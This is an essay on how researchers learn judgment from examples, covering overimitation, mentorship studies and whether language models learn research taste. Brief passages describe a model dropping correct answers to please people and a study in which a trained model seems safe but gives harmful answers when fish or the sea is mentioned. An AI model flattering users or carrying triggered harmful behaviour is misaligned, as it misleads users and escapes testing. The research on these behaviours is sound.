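Learners may benefit more from an example if they work out the reason for each step. In a 1989 study, Chi and colleagues asked a small group of students to think aloud while studying worked physics examples, then gave them new problems. The students who solved more of the new problems had explained the examples to themselves more, for instance by working out why a step followed from a physical law. They had also more often noticed when they didn't understand something.

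The better students might have explained more because they already understood more, so this study doesn't show that explaining caused them to learn. Later experiments addressed this by prompting only some learners to explain. In a 2018 meta-analysis of such experiments, Bisra and colleagues found that the prompts improved learning moderately on average.

Asking people for explanations can change how they think, which is a problem in a think-aloud study of experts but is the purpose when teaching learners. Learners can usually check their explanation of a physics solution against the laws of physics. But when they explain why a researcher dropped a project, they can easily come up with a sensible reason that had nothing to do with the decision. They therefore need to see the researcher's own reason after giving theirs, though the researcher's may be wrong too.

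Experts may not provide the most useful examples for every purpose. In 2001, Hinds, Patterson and Pfeffer had experts and beginners teach novices to wire electronic circuits. Novices taught by beginners did better on the task they had been taught, but those taught by experts did better on a different task in the same field. The experts gave more abstract explanations, which seems to have made the first task harder but helped novices apply what they had learned to the second.

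If this applies to research, a newcomer who needs to get an experiment working this week might learn more from someone who first did it last month. Thomas Kwa's diary would be more useful for this than an essay by a senior researcher, though the essay might help more when the newcomer moves on to a different project. However, wiring a circuit is a much more clearly defined task than getting an experiment working or moving to a new project.

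### Watching can inflate confidence

In a survey of 500 people reported in *Easier Seen Than Done* (Kardas and O'Brien, 2018), 63% said that watching others was the first kind of help they looked for when learning a skill, and 72% thought it was the most effective.

Kardas and O'Brien then tested whether repeated watching improved performance as much as people expected. In three experiments, people watched a video lasting a few seconds, either once or 20 times in a row. The video showed someone throwing a dart into the bull's-eye, doing the moonwalk, or tracing a maze in a computer game with reversed controls. The viewers then tried the task once, without practicing first.

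| Task | Participants | Average predicted score after 1 viewing | Average predicted score after 20 viewings | Average actual score after 1 viewing | Average actual score after 20 viewings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darts (0 to 100 points) | 193 | 34 | 44 | 27 | 21 |
| Moonwalk (rated from 1 to 10) | 100 | 3.2 | 4.5 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| Maze game (0 to 100%) | 270 | 56 | 68 | 48 | 49 |

In all three experiments, people who had watched 20 times predicted significantly higher scores than those who had watched once, but did not perform significantly better. In the darts experiment, different people made the predictions and threw the darts. Afterwards, 58% of those who had watched the moonwalk 20 times thought they had done worse than they had predicted, compared with 32% of those who had watched once.

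Further experiments suggest why this happens. Repeated watching helped people keep track of the steps, but it didn't teach them how the steps feel to perform. People who held the pins after watching juggling were less likely to think they had improved.

Everyone in these experiments saw the video at least once, so Kardas and O'Brien tested only whether 19 more viewings helped, not whether people learn anything from watching. They also tested people immediately, without letting them practise. Someone who had watched the moonwalk 20 times might have improved faster over a week of practice. A recorded research session is also very different from a few seconds of video on repeat, and research judgment is not a physical skill.

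Still, viewers of a research recording could easily make the same mistake. When a researcher says "this looks like a bug" and finds one, each step can seem obvious to a viewer who hasn't had to stare at the graph without knowing whether anything was wrong. Many of the people who tried the moonwalk realised straight away that they had done worse than they predicted, but a junior researcher who has become overconfident about choosing projects might not find out for a year.

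Written records may carry less of this risk. In another of the experiments, 1,003 people rated, from 1 to 7, their chances of pulling a tablecloth out from under a set of dishes. Those who watched the trick 20 times gave an average rating of 3.9, compared with 3.1 for those who watched it once. Having a minute instead of five seconds to read instructions made no significant difference. But a diary is a story rather than a list of instructions, and nobody seems to have tested whether reading a story about research makes people overconfident.

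Watching can also affect how people judge others. In a follow-up experiment presented on a poster, Wald (2020) found that people who watched a successful performance 20 times judged someone else's failed attempt more harshly than people who watched the performance once. They were less harsh if they had tried the skill themselves. Readers who mostly see successful research might similarly be too hard on Kwa for taking 14 days to discover that his Go program was playing in the corners. They might judge him more fairly if they first tried to decide for themselves what to check.

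### Pause-and-predict

Learners can do this with any record of research by using pause-and-predict. They stop before the researcher's next decision, write down what they would do and why, and then compare this with what the researcher did. Viewers of Neel Nanda's recorded session did something similar when they paused it to guess what came next. ShadowBox suggests they should also have written down their reasons.

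Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a language model abandons correct answers to please people. She takes 200 questions that the model has answered correctly and replies to each answer with "I don't think that's right." The model switches to a wrong answer 31% of the time. The recording of her reasoning stops there, and the learner has to choose what the researcher should do next.

The learner writes, "Test 2,000 questions. With only 200, the true figure could be quite different from 31%." This concern is sensible, because the margin of error is about 6 percentage points either way with 200 questions and would be about 2 with 2,000.

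When the recording resumes, the researcher reruns the test with the same 200 questions, but this time she replies to each answer with "Please answer again." She explains that the model may change its answers whenever anyone asks twice. If so, the 31% is weak evidence that it is trying to please people.

The learner doubted the number's precision, but the researcher was unsure whether it measured what she wanted to measure. A larger test would have made the number more precise without settling her question. The learner could write, "Before measuring an effect more precisely, find out how big the number would be without the effect." That is more useful than "run the test again with a different message", which describes what this researcher did but would rarely apply to another project.

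Suppose the model switches its answer 27% of the time when the researcher asks it to answer again. Disagreeing with the model then seems to add only 4 percentage points, which could well be chance with 200 questions, so testing 2,000 is now a good idea. The learner had a reasonable plan but chose it one step too early. Scoring only whether the learner's choice matched the researcher's would have counted it as a failure.

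The comparison works only if the record includes a reason. Researchers often don't explain what they do, so someone may need to interview them soon afterwards. Even if their explanation is false, the learner in this example can see for themselves that the second test answers an important question.

Several researchers could also say what they would do at the same point, before seeing what the original researcher did. One might first read 20 of the model's wrong answers to check whether the model had been correcting errors in the questions. If the researchers disagreed, the learner would know not to treat one person's habit as the right answer.

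Someone also has to choose where to pause. The learner then knows from the pause that there is a decision to make, but in real research, noticing this can be the hardest part. A researcher who sees "31%" and goes straight to trying to fix the model may never realise there was anything to decide. Klein and Borders describe a version of ShadowBox that helps with this, in which learners watch a video, click whenever they notice something relevant, and explain why. They later compare the timing and reasons for their clicks with the experts'. Fadde (2012), in *What's Wrong with this Picture*, proposes a similar method in which novices add notes to a video and then compare them with an expert's. A learner using a research recording could pause whenever they thought the researcher should reconsider something, then check whether the researcher did.

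Listing options can also give away the answer. Klein and Borders acknowledge that ShadowBox's ready-made options are strong prompts, though they make answers easy to score. In the invented example, a learner who saw "ask the model to answer again" in a list might have recognised it as the best choice without having thought of it themselves. Learners should therefore write their own answer before looking at any options.

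Preparing all this would take a reasonable amount of work. The four ShadowBox scenarios contained between 12 and 16 decision points in total, and a few hours of recorded research might provide a similar number. Different learners could use those decision points for years, although the technical details would go out of date.

### Why nobody has tested this on choosing problems

Pause-and-predict would be easiest to test on decisions with checkable answers. For example, researchers could collect recordings in which something went wrong and the cause later became clear, such as the probable one-word mistake in Nanda's code. One group of learners would watch the recordings straight through, another would pause and predict, and a third would spend the same time on their own experiments. All three groups would then try to find faults in new projects by other researchers. This would show whether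 learners had got better at finding faults or had only learned to predict one person.

Training in how to choose a research problem is much harder to test. Learners would need months to find out whether they had chosen well, and luck might affect the outcome more than training did. Suppose training raised the share of projects that succeed from 20% to 30%, a very large improvement. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, a trial would need about 290 people in each group, so it would have to follow nearly 600 researchers through whole projects. Someone would also have to decide what counted as success.

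In a cheaper trial, experienced researchers could rate learners' project proposals without knowing who had received the training. But like the military trials, this would measure agreement with experts. Learners might write proposals that the raters liked more without choosing projects that turned out better.

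## When does copying a researcher carry the style without the reasons?

Copying a good researcher goes wrong when the learner picks up their habits but lacks the knowledge, tools or circumstances that make those habits work. These conditions are usually harder to see than the habits. The physicist Richard Feynman (1974) described an extreme case in *Cargo Cult Science*, a talk to students graduating from Caltech. In his telling, South Sea islanders had seen planes land with valuable goods during the war and wanted the planes to return. They copied the look of an airfield by building runways, lighting fires along them, and seating a man in a hut with wooden headphones and bamboo antennas, but no planes landed.

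Feynman thought much research in education and psychology followed the forms of science in the same way, but generally lacked the habit of reporting everything that might make one's own result wrong. He knew of no course that taught this habit, and said teachers hoped students would catch on "by osmosis". Yet he explained it in a few sentences, so it was relational tacit knowledge in Collins's sense.

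Feynman also told a story about a psychology student at Cornell. Other researchers had found that rats behaved a certain way under certain conditions, and she wanted to know if changing the conditions would change the behavior. Feynman told her to repeat the original experiment first, so she would know that any change came from the new conditions. Her professor refused, because someone had already done that experiment and repeating it would waste time. Feynman thought this was the general policy in psychology then. A student who followed the professor's example would have learned to run experiments that looked like everyone else's but couldn't answer her question.

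A researcher who has learned only the outward form of good work may never find out that anything is missing, because they may still publish papers and get hired. The islanders in the cargo cult story could see that their imitation had failed, because no planes came.

### The two-week rule

Even a good habit can fail when someone else adopts it. Suppose a senior researcher drops any idea that shows no signal within two weeks, where a signal is an early sign that the idea works. A novice who has watched her adopts the same rule. Each of their ideas has a 30% chance of working. If an idea works, she has an 80% chance of seeing a signal in time, and the novice has a 30% chance. Ideas that don't work never show a signal. If each of them tries 100 ideas, they should expect roughly these results:

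| | Senior researcher | Novice |
|---|---|---|
| Working ideas | 30 | 30 |
| Working ideas that show a signal in two weeks | 24 | 9 |
| Working ideas dropped | 6 | 21 |
| All ideas dropped | 76 | 91 |
| Chance that a dropped idea would have worked | 8% | 23% |

The last row is the number of working ideas dropped divided by the total number of ideas dropped. For the senior researcher, this is (0.3 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7), or about 8%. For the novice, it is (0.3 × 0.7) / (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7), or about 23%. Under the same rule, the senior researcher loses 20% of her working ideas and the novice loses 70%.

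The researcher may see signals sooner than someone copying her because her code already runs, because she knows which models tend to show an effect, or because she can spot a faint pattern in a messy graph. Her rule includes none of this, and she may not mention it because she takes it for granted.

Even so, dropping the idea can be sensible if the novice has plenty of equally good ones. A new idea has a 30% chance of working, compared with 23% for the old one. If a working idea always has a 30% chance of showing the novice a signal in any two weeks, a new idea has a 9% chance of showing one in the next two weeks, and the old idea has a 7% chance. But perhaps the novice spent most of the first two weeks getting the code to run. If the old idea works, it might now have a 60% chance of showing a signal in the next two weeks. Its overall chance of showing one would then be 14%, which is higher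 than the new idea's 9%. So the novice needs to know why nothing has shown up yet, and the rule doesn't take that into account.

The novice would also be wrong to conclude that the 91 dropped ideas were all bad. Of these, 21 would have worked, and a novice who counts them as failures will come to distrust them and perhaps similar ideas later. The novice would have to wait about nine weeks to be as sure as the senior researcher is after two, if the chance of a signal stayed the same throughout.

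A more useful version of the rule is to stop if an idea has shown nothing by the time a working idea probably would have. To estimate that time, the novice could reproduce a few results that others have confirmed and see how long each takes to appear. Papers would provide similar information if they stated how many runs a success takes, as Collins suggests.

### Overimitation

People readily copy visible actions, even ones that don't help achieve the goal, a tendency psychologists call overimitation. In 2005, Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten showed children and chimpanzees how to get a reward out of a box, using both necessary and unnecessary actions. When the box was opaque, both species often copied everything. When it was transparent and the unnecessary actions were visibly pointless, the chimpanzees left them out but the children still copied them.

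Lyons, Young and Keil (2007) named this behaviour overimitation in *The hidden structure of overimitation*. They tested children aged three to five with puzzle boxes and told them to avoid silly steps. Yale Alumni Magazine's *Question authority* describes one puzzle in which an adult turned a wire cage 180 degrees before taking a toy turtle out of a container. Many children turned the cage too. According to the study's abstract, quoted in MindBlog's *The hidden structure of over-imitation* (2007), children often couldn't stop themselves from copying, even under time pressure and after direct warnings. Lyons and colleagues think that when children see an adult deliberately do something to an object, they come to believe the action is part of how the object works.

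*Social Learning in the Real-World* found that most adults and children at a zoo copied irrelevant actions when opening a transparent puzzle box. The researchers had someone demonstrate the actions once to visitors, who thought this person was another visitor. The person didn't try to teach them and walked away before they had a turn. Some think that children copy for social reasons, such as wanting to please the adult, but those reasons can't easily explain this result.

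*Is the Cultural Transmission of Irrelevant Tool Actions in Adult Humans* cites earlier findings that adults copy irrelevant actions more faithfully than preschool children do. Failure may strengthen this tendency. In *Carry-over effects of tool functionality and previous unsuccessfulness increase overimitation in children*, children overimitated more after being unsuccessful. A researcher whose first three projects have failed may similarly be tempted to copy everything a successful colleague does.

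Opening a box is much simpler than doing research, and participants in these experiments had little reason to leave out a harmless action. But a novice watching a researcher is in roughly the position of someone facing the opaque box, where even chimpanzees copied everything. Copying everything is sensible when leaving out a vital step would be worse than including a pointless one, as it was for the laser builders who copied the awkward frame. It wastes time when the pointless step takes months, like machining the laser's electrodes too precisely.

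Recordings may encourage less of this copying than working alongside someone. Marsh, Ropar and Hamilton (2014), in *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children*, tested 94 children aged five to eight and found that older ones copied more unnecessary actions when they watched a live demonstrator than when they watched a video. If this holds for researchers, someone learning from a recording may find it easier to leave out a habit that seems pointless, but they can't ask the researcher whether it is.

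### Prestige

Learners also have to decide whom to copy, usually without being able to judge skill directly. In 2001, Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White argued that people solve this by noticing whom others respect and listen to. In their theory, learners defer to a skilled person partly in exchange for being allowed close enough to learn. Other people can then use this deference as a clue to who is skilled. But it is hard to tell which of a successful person's habits caused the success, so learners tend to copy a broad range of them, including some that had nothing to do with it.

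This is mainly a theoretical argument about how human psychology evolved, but it fits some findings about children. *Evidence for a sex effect during overimitation* notes that children choose whom to copy according to familiarity, age and trustworthiness. None of these directly measures how good someone is at the task.

Prestige is a reasonable guide if the first people to defer to someone had good evidence of skill. It becomes less reliable as more people defer because others do. If 5 people admire a researcher because they have checked her work, and another 500 admire her because the first 5 do, a newcomer who counts 505 admirers is relying on only 5 people's assessments.

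### When copying works without understanding

People who copy without knowing the reasons can still get excellent results. In 2019, Maxime Derex and colleagues asked French university students to make a wheel roll down a sloping one-metre track as fast as possible. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that students could put in 12 positions, giving 20,736 possible arrangements. The students worked in chains of five, with five attempts each. Every student after the first in a chain saw the previous student's last two arrangements and their speeds.

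Across 14 chains, the average wheel speed on students' final attempts rose from 123.6 metres an hour for the first student in each chain to 145.7 for the fifth, out of a possible maximum of about 154. The students' understanding of the wheels did not improve. When asked to predict which wheel in each of ten pairs would be faster, the first students averaged 4.6 correct answers and the fifth about 4.5. Random guessing among the three possible answers would give 3.3.

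In another 14 chains, students could also pass on a written theory of what made the wheel fast. This made no clear difference to the wheels' speed and little to students' understanding. The speed depended on how close the weights were to the axle and where the wheel's centre of mass was. Of the 56 students who received a theory, only six got one that covered both factors. Those who received a theory about one factor tended to try only wheels that fitted it, and they understood the other factor less well than students who had received no theory.

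Prompting learners to explain examples to themselves usually helps them, but this experiment shows that an incomplete explanation from someone else can narrow what they try. A mentor who says "I drop ideas after two weeks because good ideas show up quickly" is also giving an incomplete explanation. It is true for her, but it draws a novice's attention away from the possibility that their own slow code is delaying the results.

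The students also had several advantages that researchers often lack. Each run took less than a minute and measured speed in the same way for everyone. The physics stayed the same from the first student to the fifth. A bad arrangement cost only a little money, so students could change the one they inherited and keep whatever worked better. The wheels got faster because of these changes, which copying alone would not have produced.

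In some research tasks, such as rewording a prompt or speeding up a program, a novice can copy an expert's settings, change them one at a time and keep the improvements without knowing why they help. Choosing a project isn't like this, because the result may take months and depend on luck. The novice also usually sees only the expert's successful choices, whereas students in the experiment saw the scores for both arrangements they inherited, good or bad.

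### Protégés who change topic

In *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields*, Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020) found that students who stayed closest to their mentors' research did worse than those who moved away from it. This suggests that students don't benefit mainly from copying that research. The study followed 37,157 mentors and protégés in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics, who published nearly 1.2 million papers between 1960 and 2017.

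Talented students tend to end up with talented mentors, which makes it hard to tell how much a mentor contributes. Ma and colleagues therefore compared mentors who later won a scientific prize with mentors who didn't, matched on 11 attributes up to the year of the prize, including field, citations, number of papers, number of students and university rank. Among the future prizewinners' protégés, they counted only those who had graduated before the prize. The two groups of protégés got their first jobs at similarly ranked universities, which suggests they seemed equally promising at the time.

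Before further adjustment, protégés of future prizewinners were 5.2 times as likely as the comparison group to win a prize themselves. After Ma and colleagues accounted for other differences, these protégés were 2.1 times as likely to win one and 1.4 times as likely to enter the US National Academy of Sciences. (The abstract gives a range of two to four times.) For about ten years after graduating, the comparison group had better records, including an average of 37 citations a year against 28, but the order then reversed. Comparing mentors by their students' early citations would therefore have led to the wrong choice.

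In both groups, protégés were more successful if they studied different topics from their mentor and wrote a smaller share of their papers with that mentor. The size of the coauthorship effect is unclear. According to the paper's text, going from no joint papers to only joint papers lowers the log odds of winning a prize by 1.5, which would cut the odds by about 78%, but the regression table implies a cut of about 94%.

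Neither result shows that changing topic causes success. Scientists who are already doing well may have more freedom to change. The share of papers written with a supervisor also falls automatically as a career gets longer. Someone who leaves research soon after a doctorate may have written almost everything with their supervisor, which is unlikely for someone who publishes for 30 years. Ma and colleagues list many controls, but not the number of papers a protégé wrote or the length of the protégé's career.

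Mentors who later win prizes may pass on tacit knowledge, such as how to select problems and frame questions, which students can use on new topics. Ma and colleagues call this "a possible account" of their findings and say future work should measure tacit knowledge directly. A 2020 news report presented this possibility as the main result, under the headline *Sharing of tacit knowledge is most important aspect of mentorship, study finds*. The mentors might equally have passed on their contacts, since someone about to win a prize may know the people who award it. Undark's *What Matters Most on the Road to Scientific Success?* describes research in which prizes and other honours tended to stay within narrow networks.

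In Kellogg Insight, Uzzi reasonably advises mentees to use their mentor's tacit knowledge to break new ground, but mentors may not reward those who do. Ma and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 62 highly productive mentors named their most successful protégés and overwhelmingly chose people whose careers were essentially the same as their own. A student who treats a mentor's approval as the test of good judgment could learn to resemble the mentor instead.

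### What good work is supposed to look like

A whole field can keep habits after the reasons for them are gone. Steven Byrnes, a former academic physicist who works on AI alignment, described several in a 2024 essay that LessWrong lists under research taste. He thinks academics' "aesthetic," their intuitive sense of what a finished project should look like, draws them to work that seems clever and new, concerns a fashionable topic, and obviously took a lot of effort. If research taste is the ability to find projects that will succeed, someone with a poor idea of what success looks like will develop bad taste, however good they become at choosing projects that fit that idea.

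Byrnes thinks people seldom notice such an aesthetic unless they rebel against it. This makes it easy to pass on by example. A student may see a supervisor always add another experiment before submitting a paper, without realising that it is there to impress reviewers.

But outsiders can also mistake a choice made for good reasons for a matter of style. Byrnes cited a 22-page paper by Rohin Shah and others as an example of academic conventions making a simple point too long. Shah replied that the main paper would have been about as long if he had written it as a blog post for the same readers. Its appendices proved a theorem that people would otherwise have had to take on trust. He had built working examples partly because some people wouldn't otherwise have believed the method was possible, and some still didn't. Byrnes added a correction and apologised.

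Readers of alignment forums have their own tastes. One commenter thought LessWrong rewarded visible effort even more than universities do. Byrnes disagreed, because two of his posts that took a month of full-time work scored 71 and 36 points, while three that he wrote in a few hours each scored 57, 60 and 121. Five posts are weak evidence, but he suspects that a catchy title and a current controversy raise a post's score more than rigour does. A newcomer who studied the highest-scoring posts to learn what good alignment research looks like might instead learn to write catchy titles and pick controversial topics.

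### Asking for the conditions

A learner with a mentor can ask about the reasons. Nanda recommends predicting a mentor's advice before hearing it and, if the prediction was wrong, finding out why. He also suggests repeating the mentor's argument back in your own words and asking what you have missed, which he considers one of his most effective ways of learning from people.

In the two-week example, the novice might say, "So you stop because a good idea would have shown something by now." The senior researcher might reply that this is true only once the code is running, so she wouldn't count a week spent fixing bugs. The novice now knows one condition the rule depends on, and might learn others by asking her when she last broke it.

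The researcher's explanation could be wrong, as Nisbett and Wilson's experiments suggest, but the novice can check whether the code was running. The researcher may also find that she has no good reason for what she did. Nanda warns that new researchers often assume everything in a paper was reasonable or done on principle, when even great papers contain flaws and makeshift choices.

Mentors may not realise how much their advice depends on what they know. In *Taste = saying things that are obvious*, David Demitri Africa (2026) writes that the alignment researcher Geoffrey Irving often changes how Africa thinks about a problem, yet Irving describes his own suggestions as just things that seem obvious. For a project on whether AI models can tell when they are being tested, Irving suggested a way to replay data from real use that needed few resources. Africa and a collaborator tried a different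 approach first, and only discovered a few months later that replaying the data worked very well. On another project, they only partly followed Irving's suggestion to map out the possible designs for a training document. Their results were good but hard to interpret, and Africa wishes they had done more of the mapping.

Africa remembers these two cases because the advice seemed right afterwards, and he doesn't say how often Irving's suggestions failed. His explanation is still plausible. What seems obvious to Irving depends on background knowledge that his listeners don't share. Someone who copied his style exactly, by saying whatever seemed obvious to *them*, would probably be much less helpful.

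### When taste goes out of date

A habit can also outlast the reasons for it. One contributor to the alignment forums models research taste as a stock of rules of thumb that people build up from experiments, whether their own or those they learn about from textbooks and expert interviews. Each discovery moves the field into less familiar territory, where the old rules are less reliable. In this model, reading every textbook and interview would give someone a one-time boost that wears off, and the contributor isn't sure how large the boost could be.

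The more specific a piece of research taste is, the sooner it probably goes out of date. Feynman's advice to report what might be wrong with your own result is as good now as it was in 1974. A rule about which technique to try first may last only until there is a better technique. Nanda's team has changed direction since his early recordings, so someone who learned from them which projects to choose might now choose ones he would turn down, though his way of investigating a confusing graph may be much less dated.

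Numerical rules are likely to go out of date faster than the reasoning behind them. If new tools let the senior researcher do two weeks' work in three days, she could start dropping ideas that show no signs of working after three days. A novice who had learned the two-week rule from an old recording would spend 11 days longer than necessary on each one. Records would stay useful for longer if researchers noted their tools and roughly how long each step took.

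### Many newcomers copying a few people

A habit that is harmless in one person can be a problem when a whole field adopts it. Feynman's example was Robert Millikan's measurement of the electron's charge, which was slightly too low because Millikan had used the wrong value for the viscosity of air. As Feynman told it, later results rose gradually instead of jumping to the right value, because physicists looked harder for errors when their number was well above Millikan's than when it was close to his.

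Alignment may have a similar problem, because newcomers have few researchers to imitate. LessWrong's page on research taste lists 30 posts, and Ethan Perez wrote or co-wrote two of the five highest-scoring. His advice may well deserve its prominence, but he acknowledges that it doesn't suit everyone.

Suppose ten newcomers each choose a different research direction, and each direction has a 20% chance of being valuable. There is an 89% chance that at least one of them chooses well. If all ten instead copy an expert whose direction has a 30% chance, each newcomer's chances improve, but there is a 70% chance that all ten choose badly. Some directions need ten people to make progress, and in those cases copying can still be better. But each newcomer sees only their own improved chances, so nobody has much reason to try something else.

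Learning from more than one person may help. Wuestman, Frenken and Wanzenböck (2020), in *A genealogical approach to academic success*, studied over 95,000 scientists in mathematics and related parts of physics and chemistry. Those who had several doctoral supervisors were later more successful than those who had one. Having supervisors from different intellectual backgrounds made both success and failure more likely, which Wuestman and colleagues attribute to the risks of combining unrelated expertise. They measured success by how many doctoral students a scientist later supervised, which is a better measure of influence than of judgment.

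A second mentor also helps the learner tell which habits are only style. If one good researcher drops an idea after two weeks without results and another waits three months, the learner has a reason to ask how their projects differ.

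## How much research judgment do language models pick up from written research?

Developers train language models on far more research writing than anyone could read in a lifetime. If people can learn research taste by reading, a model has had more opportunity to learn it than any student, so testing a model's taste partly tests how much of it can be learned from written research.

Testing how well models choose experiments only partly shows how much judgment they pick up from written research, because developers also train them in other ways, such as rewarding them for solving maths and programming problems. A model that chooses well may not have learned to do so from papers. If it chooses badly, its training data may contain far more papers than diaries and recordings of work in progress, or current training may fail to extract the judgment that the data contains.

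### Copying answers

In 2023, many developers were trying to improve weak models cheaply by training them on a stronger model's answers. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained several models to imitate ChatGPT in this way (*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, 2023). About 70 crowd workers compared the imitators' answers with ChatGPT's, without knowing which was which, and rated about 70% of the imitators' answers as equal or better. But on tests of factual knowledge, programming and problem solving, the imitators did no better than before the training, and sometimes did worse.

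One question was how one type of learning algorithm improved on an older one. Like ChatGPT, the imitator gave an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but its answer was completely wrong. A crowd worker who didn't know the subject could easily have missed this.

Imitation worked much better on a narrow task. After training on about 6,000 of ChatGPT's questions and answers about the kind of facts found in Wikipedia, a model came close to ChatGPT's accuracy on similar questions. So the models could learn more than style, but only where the training examples covered the material being tested. Starting with a more capable model improved general ability far more than adding examples did.

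### Copying reasoning

By 2025, developers could also train models on reasoning traces, the long working that some models write before they answer. A trace includes false starts, checks and changes of approach. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 17,000 traces from a stronger one. The trained model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 16.7% to 56.7%.

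To find out which features of the traces mattered, they damaged 4,618 correct traces in different ways and trained a fresh copy of the model on each version. They trained another fresh copy on the same number of traces that had reached wrong answers.

| Training material | Average score on four maths tests |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 56.7% |
| Correct traces | 66.3% |
| Traces with wrong final answers | 63.1% |
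| Correct traces with phrases such as "wait" removed | 63.0% |
| Correct traces with 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| Correct traces with all digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| Correct traces with all steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| Correct traces with all steps swapped for steps from other traces | 44.5% |
| Final solutions only, with all the earlier thinking deleted | 49.5% |

Li and colleagues concluded that the structure of a trace matters more than the correctness of its content. Traces with wrong answers were nearly as useful for training as correct ones, and most of the 3.2-point gap came from three AIME problems. Content matters less than one might expect, but it still matters. A trace that ends in a wrong answer can contain many correct steps, and replacing every digit in the traces ruined the model's performance.

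The last row is the most relevant to learning from papers. The final solutions included a step-by-step explanation, so they were much like a well-written paper, and training on them alone left the model worse than when it started. The full traces, with their dead ends and corrections, made it better. (The shortened versions also trained the model to write shorter answers, which may account for some of the loss.)

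### What "style" means after this result

In the ChatGPT experiment, style meant a confident tone and a tidy layout, which made answers look better without making them more accurate. The equivalent in a reasoning trace is a word like "wait" or "alternatively". When Li and colleagues trained a model on traces with two-thirds of the steps deleted, it used such words 45 times as often as the original model but scored slightly lower. When they trained on traces with the steps shuffled, over 92% of the model's responses began with a phrase like "Alternatively" or "Wait", though there was nothing yet to reconsider.

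*Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) compared models trained on traces with models trained only by rewarding correct answers. The models trained on traces often used "wait" and "maybe", while the others almost never did. The paper suggests this may indicate more active exploration of alternatives, but the results above are a reason for caution, because the words alone can't show that a model is exploring alternatives.

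The order of the steps is also a matter of form, but it affects what the model does next. A model that has learned to check its results, and to go back if a check fails, will catch some of its own mistakes. Similarly, a researcher who said "I'm confused" as often as Neel Nanda does would be copying his wording, while one who listed the confusing observations and tested one of them would be copying a way of working.

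A way of working helps only a learner who knows enough to use it. The model in the table could already answer more than half of the questions. A weaker model improved only marginally after training on correct traces. It had solved fewer than 10% of the problems on one of the tests, even with eight attempts at each. Polanyi similarly argued that maxims help only people who already have some practical knowledge of the skill.

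Models can also copy a step without the reason for it, much as people do when they overimitate. *From Harm to Help* (2025) describes a model that saw a worked example about using the digits 1 to 8 to make two four-digit numbers as close together as possible. The example split the digits into two groups that each added up to about 18. When the model then had to arrange the same digits into a number divisible by 22, it concluded that the digits in odd positions and those in even positions must each add up to 18. This is correct, but it follows from the rule for divisibility by 11, which the model had ignored. Someone who checked only the conclusion would have thought the model understood the problem.

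### Choosing between ideas

Research ideas have no answer key, so a test of a model's research taste needs another standard. TastyBench, a small test published on LessWrong in December 2025, used citations. It ranked 38 papers from early 2024 about improving language models through reinforcement learning by how quickly they gained citations in their first 15 months. Models read a summary of each paper's main idea and chose between papers two at a time. TastyBench then compared the ranking produced by these choices with the citation ranking.

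Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 all did about equally badly on the test. When Gemini had each paper's full introduction and methods section, its ranking correlated with the real one at 0.525, where 1 would be a perfect match. But those sections often discuss the results, which reveals some of the answer. No researchers took the test, so it can't show whether people would have done better.

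*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) went further, using citations to train one model to judge papers and another to propose ideas. Its conclusion that models can learn scientific taste from this kind of feedback may be right, but a model that predicts citations well has also learned which topics are fashionable, and Steven Byrnes would not call that good taste. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) used a firmer standard, training models to predict which of two ideas would score higher on a benchmark. This avoids the problem of fashion, but the models don't have to judge whether the benchmark is worth improving on, because someone has already decided that it is.

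*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), the test closest to choosing alignment projects, used researchers' own preferences. Ten AI safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. At first, they agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. When researchers were strongly confident after discussion, colleagues outside their pair agreed 68% of the time.

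For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in which a confident researcher had scored one at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale. Other researchers scored the same proposal higher 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the confident researcher 60% of the time, and no other model did detectably better than chance.

The 77% measures agreement on unusually clear cases, and nobody carried out the projects to see which were good. Some of the researchers' disagreements in the recorded discussions weren't about taste. In 17% of disagreements, one of them had misread the proposal. In 23%, they had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would work in new situations. In 21%, they weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently.

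Some of the models' mistakes came from giving too much weight to how well each proposal answered its question, even though their instructions told them not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same one. Some models may therefore have better judgment than their scores suggest.

Baig and colleagues also showed models examples of the researchers' preferences, which helped some models but not others. The models' explanations often relied on crude rules about, for example, which techniques a particular researcher liked.

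### Predicting the next experiment

Another way to test models is to hide part of a paper and ask them what the researchers did next. *Can frontier models autocomplete safety research* (2026) did this with four recent alignment papers. It showed seven models each paper's main finding and asked them to propose up to 64 follow-up experiments. Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether any proposal matched the experiment behind one of the hidden findings.

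| Paper | Hidden findings | Matched by Fable 5, on average | Matched by GPT-5.5, on average | Matched by at least one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Model Spec Midtraining* | 8 | 4.2 | 6.0 | 8 |
| *Prefill Awareness* | 12 | 6.0 | 8.8 | 11 |
| *Alignment Pretraining* | 9 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 7 |
| *Conditional Misalignment* | 7 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 2 |

(The averages are for 64 proposals, over four runs.)

The results varied more between papers than between models. *Conditional Misalignment* found that a model trained partly on recipes for poisonous fish could seem safe in ordinary tests but give harmful answers to questions that mentioned fish or the sea. The tested models predicted two natural extensions, such as changing the proportion of poisonous recipes. The other five hidden findings were about inoculation prompting, in which developers tell a model to misbehave during training so that it will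 behave well without that instruction. No model made this connection. Even when shown one of those five findings, models proposed the most closely related experiment in only about a quarter of runs.

This suggests that models can predict many of the standard checks that follow a finding, which papers often describe, but have more trouble predicting an unexpected link between two lines of work. However, the evidence comes from only four papers, and no researchers tried the task for comparison. A researcher also couldn't run 64 experiments to find the six worth doing.

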